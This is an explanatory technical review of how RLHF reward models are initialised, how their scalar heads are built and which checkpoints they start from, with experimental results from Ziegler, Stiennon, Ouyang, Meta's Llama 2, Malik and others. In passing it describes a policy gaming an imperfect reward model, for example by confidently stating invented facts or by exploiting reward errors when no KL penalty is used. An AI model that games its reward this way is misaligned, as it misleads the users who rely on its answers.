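A copy of the reward model is a natural starting point for the value network because the two should give nearly the same number at the end of a response. The copy still has to learn to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, because it was trained on comparisons only to score complete ones.

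Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues separated them so that early updates to the value function could not damage the pretrained policy, and they initialised the value function from the reward model. In a direct test, separate networks earned clearly more reward than a shared one. The test does not show how much the reward model's weights contributed, because it did not compare different starting points for the value function.

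This takes more memory because training now involves four networks: the policy, the original model needed for the KL penalty, the reward model and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues made all four the same size, so training a policy with 6.7 billion parameters involved about 27 billion parameters in total and took around 320 GPU-days.

### How closely should the reward model match the policy?

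Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The largest policy was about 29 times the size of the reward model.

One reason for using a smaller reward model was to save compute. Training the largest policy would have involved 700 billion parameters if the reward model and value function had 175 billion each, but it involved 362 billion with the smaller ones. The other reason was that reward models with 175 billion parameters trained less stably, which made them worse starting points for the value function, although they could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward models trained well at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally strong policies. Using one reward model throughout also made it easier to see how the policy's size affected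 the results.

For *Llama 2*, Meta instead started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model, so that both would contain the same knowledge. According to the report, a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations (made-up facts).

Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened. The chat model's weights contain the right date, and the labellers look it up, but the reward model has no information about the bridge. It cannot learn to prefer the right date to a wrong one, so it may learn to reward features that often accompany correct answers, such as a confident tone and precise figures. The policy can then earn a high reward by confidently stating an invented date.

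This is plausible, but the report gives it as a reason for the design and does not test it by comparing different starting points. InstructGPT is only weak evidence against it. Despite the small reward model, the InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. A reward model can check such answers against the prompt, so it needs little knowledge of its own. Malik and colleagues found that policies train better on a reward model built from the same starting model, which fits Meta's advice but does not show that shared knowledge is the cause.

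Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, because the two goals sometimes conflict. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

Labellers had also recorded how much better the preferred response was, and Meta added this to the loss as a margin m:

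$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected}) - m\big)$$

If the rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, the ordinary loss is 0.20. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.47, so training pushes the two rewards further apart. Meta used larger margins for clearer preferences, which improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. According to Lambert, the team dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less at larger scale.

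To get a single reward for PPO, Meta used the safety score for prompts tagged as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It used the helpfulness score for everything else. It then converted the result back to an unbounded scale and normalised it, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty.

The main choices in the four systems were:

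| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | *Llama 2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model starts from | GPT-2, further trained on books for the style tasks | GPT-3-style model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language tasks | Llama 2 chat model |
| Parameters in main reward models | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 6 billion | Up to 70 billion |
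| Human labels | Up to 60,000 choices among four texts | About 65,000 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 1.4 million comparisons, mixed with public data |
| Passes over the labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Did these papers test the pretrained start?

Ziegler and colleagues said they started from a pretrained model because a reward model for text has to understand language. To test this, one would train two reward models with the same architecture on the same comparisons, one from pretrained weights and one from random weights. None of the four papers reports such a test in its account of reward modelling.

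Ziegler and colleagues relied on evidence from other tasks. Earlier research had found that pretrained language models often do much better on tasks with labelled examples than models trained from scratch, and can learn to recognise sentiment from very few labels. Their own experiments varied the number of labels and when people provided them.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people preferred a policy trained with a reward model learned from 5,000 human labels to one trained with a small sentiment classifier 77% of the time. This result can't isolate the effect of starting weights, because the classifier also had 6 layers instead of 36 and had learned from Amazon reviews instead of comparisons between pieces of fiction.

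Stiennon and colleagues varied the size of their reward models and the amount of data, but they started each one from a fine-tuned language model.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well a language model predicts labellers' preferences without any training on comparisons. They scored each summary by its probability under the fine-tuned language model and checked how often labellers preferred the summary with the higher score. On summaries written by their smaller fine-tuned model, the probabilities from the 6.7-billion-parameter model matched the labellers' choices 62% of the time, and the reward model of the same size matched them 71% of the time. On summaries from the larger policy trained with human feedback, the figures were 47% and 62%. Training on comparisons therefore adds a lot to a pretrained model, but this experiment does not measure how much a reward model benefits from pretraining.

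Ouyang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of starting weights. Their main text says that the reward model started from the SFT model, but an appendix says that the final one started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly for historical reasons. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model, though they give no figures. All three starting points were pretrained, so they differ only in the training that followed. The two outside reward models that *Llama 2* uses as baselines were also built on pretrained models.

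For most language tasks, a reward model very likely benefits from starting as a pretrained language model. Stiennon and colleagues used 65,000 comparisons, each carrying at most one bit of information, for a total of at most about 8 kilobytes. Their language models had already trained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of text. A reward model with random weights would have to learn both English and what makes a good summary from those 8 kilobytes of labels.

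The finished reward model's scores also depended on more than which words a summary contained. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. The swap leaves nearly all the words the same, so a model that only counted words could not have done this.

Some reward models may need much less understanding. The summarisation policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained on 60,000 labels copied 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries straight from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, and they could not establish that the reward model had learned anything smarter than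 to reward copying. A simple program that looks for matching sentences could reward copying without any pretraining.

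## What does the scalar head do, and does it matter how it is initialised?

The scalar head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the backbone's representation. The particular random weights the head starts with make little difference to the finished reward model's accuracy. But an untrained head can damage the pretrained backbone early in training, and the reward model may then do worse on unfamiliar data.

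The head is a tiny part of the network. In the GPT-2 reward model of Ziegler and colleagues, it has 1,281 parameters, while the backbone has 774 million.

### A linear reward on features that change

The scalar head computes the reward as w · h + b, where h is the backbone's representation, w is the head's weights and b is a bias, so the reward is linear in h. The features in h change as the backbone trains on comparisons, unlike the hand-chosen features of a linear reward for driving.

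The main weakness of fixed features is that two items with the same features always get the same reward. Training the backbone removes this weakness because it can separate the representations of two responses that start out nearly the same. However, the loss is no longer convex, and the weights can't be interpreted as a description of what people like, because the 1,280 features don't correspond to named properties.

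Only one direction in the representation affects the reward, since moving h at right angles to w does not change w · h. Everything the backbone learns from the comparisons therefore depends on the direction of w.

The head also learns to score only complete responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, gives an example in which the head outputs −4.87 at the first token of a summary and 0.65 at the end-of-text marker, where only the latter is a reward. The outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative, whatever the summary, because they were not trained on any comparisons.

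### How an untrained head can damage the backbone

At the start of training, the head's weight vector w points in a random direction unrelated to response quality. The first updates still push the backbone's representations of preferred responses in that direction. Training soon turns w toward a better direction, but by then the backbone has changed to fit the initial one.

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022), Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed this problem in a two-layer linear network that learns to predict scores. They call the effect feature distortion: training changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data, but not those of other inputs. The head adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones.

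Suppose the correct score for a text is a + c, where a is its accuracy and c its clarity, and pretraining has already produced the single feature h = a + c, so the ideal head weight is 1. Suppose also that c is 0 in every training example. If training adjusts only the head, the weight reaches 1 and every text gets the right score. If training also adjusts the feature, in very small steps from a head weight of 0, it ends with h = 1.27a + c and a head weight of 0.79. The score is then a + 0.79c, which is correct on the training data but undervalues clarity. Starting from a head weight of 2 leads to a + 1.82c, which greatly overvalues clarity.

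Kumar and colleagues then trained image classifiers in three ways and tested them on ten sets of images that differed from the training data. In one case, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

| What they trained | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Head and backbone together | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
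| Head first, then both | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the head did better than full training on eight of the ten shifted sets. The other two closely imitate the training data. Full training still did worse when it was stopped early. Even when the researchers used the shifted images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, it reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training only the head.

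Training the head first works because a good head needs little further change, so the backbone's features change 10 to 100 times less than when everything is trained together from the start. The advantage depends on the pretrained features being good. With features from an older pretraining method, training everything together could do better, even on images that differ from the training data.

### Do small or different starting weights help?

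A common precaution is to start the head with small weights. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* follows Stiennon and colleagues in drawing each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the representation. It calls the 1/(d + 1) in their printed formula a typo, but the two formulas agree if 1/(d + 1) is the variance.

For a width of 1,280, the standard deviation of the initial weights is about 0.028. The head adds up 1,280 terms, so even weights this small give the untrained head's rewards a standard deviation of about 1, if the numbers in h are typically around 1 in size.

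*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends initialising the value function's head with small random weights or zeros. Large weights make the first value estimates wildly wrong, which makes PPO unstable. A reward model's early scores don't cause this problem, because nothing uses them until the model has finished training.

Small weights do not prevent distortion either. Kumar and colleagues' theorem covers even heads that start at exactly zero, as in the example above. With a zero head, the backbone receives no gradient on the first step, but after that both change together. Optimisers such as Adam, which Ziegler and colleagues used, also rescale the gradients, so a small gradient does not necessarily produce a small step.

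The particular random draw seems to matter little. The 2024 reproduction trained reward models from four random seeds at each of three sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points between seeds. On news articles, which were not in the training data, accuracy was 66.5%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The average reward varied far more, with a standard deviation of 2.4, which is another reason to normalise it. But all of these heads started from random weights, so they could have distorted the backbone to a similar degree.

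### Keeping the language-modelling head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, protect the backbone in a different way. They keep the original output layer that predicts the next token and add a reward head beside it, so both heads read the same representation. The loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_{\text{preferred}} \mid x)\big)$$

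L_reward is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and π is the probability that the language-modelling head gives to the preferred response. The text loss rises if the network becomes worse at writing such responses, so the backbone has to keep what it needs to write them as well as what helps it score them. The text loss has a small weight, α, which is 0.01 by default. In tests, α = 0 and α = 0.1 both gave worse results out of distribution than values in between.

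Cheng, Xie and colleagues had already trained reward models with a similar text loss in *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (2023), which they credited to Askell and colleagues (2021).

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 8,000, 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. They tested the models on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on two out-of-distribution sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench set contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent.

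| Comparisons | Method | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen backbone | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | With text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
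| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

Yang and colleagues take the 8,000-comparison results as a sign of feature distortion, but the evidence is thin. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.7 points lower than the frozen backbone on HHH-Alignment, and the two methods tied on MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons or more, ordinary fine-tuning did better on both benchmarks. If distortion lowered the HHH-Alignment score, it mattered only when there were few comparisons to train on.

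The evidence that the text loss helps is stronger, though this table doesn't fully isolate its effect. The models with the text loss also had a non-linear reward head with a hidden layer of 1,024 units, while the ordinary models had a linear head. Yang and colleagues also tested the text loss with a linear head on RewardBench. With 40,000 comparisons, it raised the average score from 64.5 to 69.5 for the Gemma model and from 68.2 to 78.3 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With 400,000, both models gained about 3 points. The non-linear head beat the linear one in only one of these four cases, by 0.1 points.

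The text loss may do more than preserve old features, because it also shows the network which responses people preferred. When Yang and colleagues trained on 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 70.3% without a text loss, 74.5% with a text loss on ordinary pretraining text, and 78.7% with one on the preferred responses. At 400,000 comparisons, the two kinds of text worked about equally well.

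Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. LoRA may itself limit distortion. In a test that trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the text loss raised the RewardBench average from 84.7 to 87.0.

The text loss also led to better policies. Yang and colleagues trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty, which makes it easy for a policy to exploit a reward model's mistakes. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' responses to 100 prompts. With Gemma reward models, the policy trained with the text-loss reward model won 68% of the comparisons and lost 27%. With Mistral reward models, it won 73% and lost 21%.

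### Heads on frozen backbones

If the backbone is frozen, the starting weights of a linear head need not matter. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that the Bradley–Terry loss on fixed features, with a fixed penalty on large weights, is strongly convex. It therefore has a single minimum, which gradient descent reaches from any starting weights.

They trained such heads on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text. The smallest head had 2,048 parameters. The training data needed no human judgements because each comparison paired a caption from the web with a copy containing an added error, such as "red fence" changed to "blue fence". On one benchmark of judgements about images, the head on the 32-billion-parameter model scored 6.6 points higher than GPT-4o. Training it took about a thousandth of the computation needed to fine-tune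 the backbone.

Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, loss scale and weight penalty, and choosing among them changed the benchmark score by only 0.03 points. Two other choices had much larger effects.

Results depended on which layer the head read and which comparisons it was trained on. The best layer was never the last. It was 4 layers below the top in the 2-billion-parameter model and 12 below in the two largest, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it beat the last layer by 5.8 points. Two heads trained on different halves of the altered captions tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting made-up details in captions.

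Frozen backbones look much better in these results than in those of Yang and colleagues, whose frozen model was the least accurate in most tests. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference, because a language model's last layer specialises in predicting the next token. The data also matters, since unfreezing the backbone improved accuracy by 11 points when Li and colleagues used 15,000 curated comparisons instead of altered captions.

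A frozen head can also be fast enough to score many candidate responses. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo and Yang, 2025) builds a reward model for best-of-n sampling entirely from linear layers applied to a language model's internal representations of each token. It outperformed the paper's baselines with less than 0.005% as many parameters.

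Another approach keeps a finished reward model and corrects its output. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, stored the final representation and reward for each response in the training data, then trained a small extra network to estimate how plausible a reward is, given the representation. To score a new response, they adjust the original reward step by step until it reaches the value the network rates most plausible.

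The extra network is less than 3% of the size of the reward model. On the RMB benchmark, it raised the average score from 42.7 to 46.0, while three ways of combining several reward models all scored slightly below the single original model. The largest gain was on pairs that test harmlessness, from 52.1 to 58.1. Since the extra network reads the same representation as the original head, it cannot recover information that the backbone has discarded.

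### Heads with several outputs

A head can also produce several scores, one for each attribute of a response. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained such heads on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates each response on attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The head is a matrix W with one column per attribute, and training minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the ratings. Training on ratings fixes the offset and scale of each score, which training on comparisons cannot do.

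Reinforcement learning still needs a single reward, which is usually a weighted sum of the attribute scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} m_k\, s_k(x,y), \qquad s(x,y) = W^\top h(x,y)$$

Here s_k is the score for attribute k and m_k is its weight. Ahrabian and colleagues tried weights in steps of 0.05, including negative ones, and kept those that ranked the most validation comparisons correctly.

With fixed weights, this is still one linear reward on h, since r = (Wm) · h, so an ordinary scalar head could compute exactly the same function. But the ratings give the backbone more to learn from than a single choice does, and engineers can change the weights later without retraining.

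The weights can also differ from person to person. Suppose response A scores 4 for correctness and 3 for verbosity, and response B scores 3.5 and 1. A reader with weights of 0.7 and −0.2 would prefer B, by 2.25 to 2.20. A reader who minds verbosity half as much, with a weight of −0.1, would prefer A, by 2.50 to 2.35. Each new reader adds only two numbers to learn. But if a reader cares about humour and no attribute measures it, no choice of weights will help. A linear reward for agents has the same problem when features are missing.

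Cheng and colleagues avoided this limit by fine-tuning the whole reward model again for each of four domains, including business and entertainment, using preferences they simulated with ChatGPT. The backbone can then learn qualities that nobody listed in advance. However, each domain needs its own network and more data, and the reward model can become worse at judging general quality.

ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, has 19 outputs and makes their weights depend on the prompt. A small gating network reads the prompt x and produces the weights g_k(x):

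$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x,y)$$

Weights that depend on the prompt could make correctness count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem. Two responses to the same prompt share these weights, so their comparison is still linear in h, but the direction that counts as better can change from one prompt to the next.

### Where in the network the preference forms

An ordinary scalar head defines one direction, so researchers can apply the trained head to the representations at earlier layers to see how far a preference has developed. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, did this and recorded the layer at which the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size.

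In a Skywork reward model with a single output, this happened on average 90% to 93% of the way through the network, or around the 29th of 32 layers. In ArmoRM, which also has 32 layers, it happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more between pairs. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's many outputs. The method may also contribute, because by default the software represents ArmoRM's head as the average of its 19 directions and ignores the prompt-dependent weights.

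The measurement covered only two reward models, each tested on about 695 pairs from RewardBench (200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity). It also shows the layer at which the preference aligns with the head, which may be much later than the layer at which the network computes it. Li and colleagues trained a new head for each layer, so they could detect information stored in other directions. In their 8-billion-parameter model, the best layer was only about two thirds of the way up.

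Nadaf tested this distinction by swapping the outputs of individual components between the preferred and rejected responses and measuring how much the reward changed. In the Skywork model, the last layers contributed most to the reward along the head's direction, but for a helpfulness pair, swapping components in the first two layers had the largest effect. Across components, the rank correlation between contribution and swap effect averaged −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. The tests used only three pairs per model, so they give a reason not to infer causes from the head's direction, but are weaker evidence of where the causes are.

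### When does the theory of linear rewards apply?

Much of the theory of learning from preferences assumes that the reward is a linear function of fixed, known features. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) cites Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) as one example. Under this assumption, theorists can prove how much data a reward model needs for a policy trained with it to be nearly optimal, provided the data covers the kinds of behaviour that matter.

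The assumption fits the early linear rewards for agents, linear heads on frozen backbones, and the weights that combine fixed attribute scores. Even in these cases, the guarantees require the true reward to be linear in the chosen features. Yang and colleagues' results with frozen models suggest that it often is not. Using 50 times as many comparisons raised the models' accuracy on familiar data only from 62.2% to 63.8%. More labels could not make up for information missing from the features, even with a non-linear head.

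The assumption does not fit the standard reward model, whose backbone trains along with the head. The backbone's weights change little because the learning rate is low, but the resulting small changes to the features account for much of what the reward model learns. With 400,000 comparisons, training the backbone raised accuracy from 63.8% to 72.1%.

Higuchi and colleagues analyse feature learning directly, in a much simpler setting. Their inputs are random vectors, and the true reward is a non-linear function of the input's component along one hidden direction. A two-layer network starts from random weights, learns the direction, and then fits its output layer with the features frozen. Training gives high-reward examples exponentially more weight, much as a policy under a KL penalty favours high-reward responses.

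A constant fraction of the network's units provably learn the hidden direction, as long as the weighting of examples by reward is not too steep at first. If it is too steep, a few misleading examples with high rewards dominate before the network has learned the features. Once it has learned them, steeper weighting can produce a better policy, but it also amplifies the remaining errors in the reward.

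This covers a case the linear theory leaves out, but it is still far from a reward model for language. The network in the proof is trained on noisy rewards instead of comparisons, and it learns its features from scratch, while a language model's reward head starts with pretrained features.

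## Which language model checkpoint should a reward model start from?

A reward model usually scores best on benchmarks when it starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. Which family of language models works best depends on the preference data. If the reward model will be used to train a policy, starting it from the same checkpoint as the policy, or a closely related one, may also help, but the evidence for this comes from only a few training runs.

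### Forty starting models

In December 2024, half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. Ahrabian and colleagues tested whether this was a good default. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using the same small dataset each time and searching for the best learning rate for each model.

They trained each model in two ways: on comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss, and on ratings of several attributes. The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best model in that group, by average accuracy on RewardBench.

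| Parameters | Training | Llama start | Best start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Comparisons | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
| Under 3 billion | Ratings | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Comparisons | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| 3 to 6 billion | Ratings | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| Over 6 billion | Comparisons | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |
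| Over 6 billion | Ratings | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 4.9 |

The paper reports gains of 3% to 14%. Size explains part of the largest gain, because Gemma 2 2B has about twice as many parameters as the Llama model in its group. But size cannot explain the gains of Qwen2.5 3B, which is slightly smaller than its Llama counterpart.

The results from comparisons are less reliable than those from ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss, and some of the scores seem to come from failed training runs. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model beat the 1-billion-parameter one by 10 points with ratings but by only 1 point with comparisons, where both scored close to chance.

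The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, which is too much compute to repeat for every new reward model, so the researchers tried to predict the best starting model from ordinary language model benchmarks. Several benchmarks correlated with reward model accuracy at 0.8 or more, but they were poor at picking out the best few models. A regression that combined two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters picked out the top 5 to 10 models better than any single benchmark. But the researchers fitted it to the same 40 models, so it may do worse on new ones.

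### Base model, SFT model or finished chat model?

A chat model starts as a pretrained base model and goes through several more stages of training, and a reward model can start from the checkpoint at any stage. The first stage after pretraining is SFT. Many developers then train the model on comparisons, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the model's probabilities directly, without a separate reward model. Some add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

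The Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint from each of these stages for Tulu 3 8B, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B base model. Meta's chat model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, comes from the same base. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from all of these checkpoints, as did Malik and colleagues in their work on RewardBench 2.

Malik and colleagues used far more data. They trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss on 270,000 comparisons from the Tulu project, 80,000 from the Skywork collection, or both. They also varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The last column of the table gives their best result for each checkpoint with both datasets. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the benchmarks and training methods differ between columns.

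| Starting checkpoint | Ahrabian and colleagues, ratings | Ahrabian and colleagues, comparisons | Malik and colleagues, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 72.9 | not reported | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 84.2 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B after DPO | 81.6 | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 58.8 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.2 | 68.7 | 72.8 |

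Both studies found that the base model was the worst starting point. Starting from an SFT model instead added 11.3 points in the first study and 3.3 in the second. In the first, most of the gain came from safety questions (from 64.7% to 84.9%) and difficult chat questions (from 53.7% to 70.8%). Accuracy on easy chat questions hardly changed, because the reward model built on the base model already got 94% of them right. Ouyang and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between starting from plain GPT-3 and from an SFT model.

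The studies seem to disagree about how the stages after SFT affect the score. Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO lowered it by 2.6 points and reinforcement learning by another 1.4. Malik and colleagues found that DPO raised it by 0.5 points and reinforcement learning made no difference. But half a point is too small to mean much, since scores in their study differed by about 1 point within each of two pairs of training runs with the same listed settings.

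When Malik and colleagues trained on only one of the two datasets, reward models started from the later checkpoints scored 0.7 to 1.5 points lower than those started from the SFT checkpoint. Their results are therefore consistent with a small loss after SFT, and suggest that the loss shrinks or disappears with enough data, perhaps because the reward model's own training makes up for differences between the checkpoints.

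The choice of benchmark may matter too. In the first study, the largest drop after SFT was in reasoning, from 85.8% to 78.5%. About 69% of RewardBench's reasoning questions are about code, and RewardBench 2 has no separate coding section.

In both studies, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did better than all the Tulu checkpoints with comparisons, beating the SFT checkpoint by 6.6 points in one and 4.6 in the other. With ratings, it scored 1 point below the SFT checkpoint. A more thorough search for settings probably doesn't explain the Instruct model's lead, since Malik and colleagues did most of their searching on the Tulu SFT checkpoint. How well a developer does the post-training seems to matter more than the stage at which it stops.

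This evidence is narrow because the stage-by-stage results come from one family of 8-billion-parameter checkpoints and each study used one benchmark. Ahrabian and colleagues checked RewardBench's labels by having three people judge 50 of the questions that their best reward models most often got wrong. The majority agreed with the official answer 98% of the time. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the benchmark may still miss qualities that matter for training a policy.

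### The best family depends on the data

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives the best RewardBench 2 score for each starting model and dataset.

| Starting checkpoint | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B after SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

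Llama was about 6 points ahead of Qwen with either dataset alone, but Qwen was slightly ahead with both. A developer who tested starting models on a small sample of the data could therefore pick the wrong one.

Other results conflict too. Ahrabian and colleagues found Qwen2.5 better than Llama at every size when they trained on comparisons. But in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which was near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 and the one built on the newer Qwen3 8B scored 78.4.

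Particular skills carry over more predictably. Qwen models are strong at maths, and the reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the maths questions right, compared with 61.7% for the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It also did slightly better than a reward model built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which got 69.9%. The Qwen advantage was already present in the base models (68.3% against 61.2%), so much of it probably comes from pretraining.

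The data mattered more for other skills. Skywork comparisons helped most with safety and with recognising answers that stay on topic, while Tulu comparisons helped most with factual accuracy.

These experiments also cast some doubt on the usual rule of training for a single pass over the data. For one reward model built on the Tulu SFT checkpoint, a second pass raised the score from 60.0 to 63.5, and a third lowered it to 61.9. At a learning rate about seven times higher, every extra pass made the model worse. For eight of the 18 combinations of starting model and data, the best reward model had trained for two passes.

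### Should the reward model and the policy share an origin?

As described earlier, Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can be good at best-of-n selection but poor at training a policy, especially if the policy and reward model started from different models. Both tests used the Tulu 3 8B SFT model. The table groups the 17 reward models used to train it with PPO and gives each group's range of scores. Each score is an average over seven sets of tasks for best-of-n or nine for PPO. Before PPO, the Tulu model's average score was 54.1.

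| Reward model's starting checkpoint | Preference data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (SFT or final) | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
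| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct were the best at choosing responses but improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. The nine built on Tulu checkpoints and trained on Tulu data improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

These results fit the advice to match the reward model to the policy, but there are other possible explanations:

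- **Llama Instruct may be a bad start for any policy.** All 17 runs trained the same policy, so they cannot separate a mismatch from a general weakness. To tell the difference, one could also train a Llama Instruct policy with both kinds of reward model. If lineage is what matters, the reward models built on Llama Instruct should win there.
- **The rewards may have had the wrong scale.** The KL penalty is effectively weaker when a reward model's scores are more spread out. The researchers repeated the runs with β at 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the gap remained. But this made the penalty weaker still, so it does not rule out that these reward models needed a stronger one. Reporting the best checkpoint from each run should have limited the damage from overoptimisation late in training.
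- **The reward models may favour their relatives' writing.** In a separate test with 977 prompts and responses from eight language models, reward models tended to rank responses from their own starting model, or its family, higher than other reward models did. A reward model built on Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama's style without making its answers better.

Differences in training prompts are less likely to explain the Llama results, because all three of these reward models were trained on the Tulu data. Prompts may explain the smaller gains from the two reward models that used only Skywork data. The argument in *Llama 2* that a reward model should know the same facts as the policy also fits the results poorly, because the Tulu and Llama Instruct models share the same pretraining.

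Another set of experiments shows no clear advantage to starting the reward model and the policy from the same model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, trained four chat models with PPO against several published reward models. One of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-8B, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also one of the four policies. Training against it raised the Llama policy's average score on 20 benchmarks by 1.9 points, compared with 2.1 and 1.6 points for two Qwen policies and 1.4 points for an InternLM policy.

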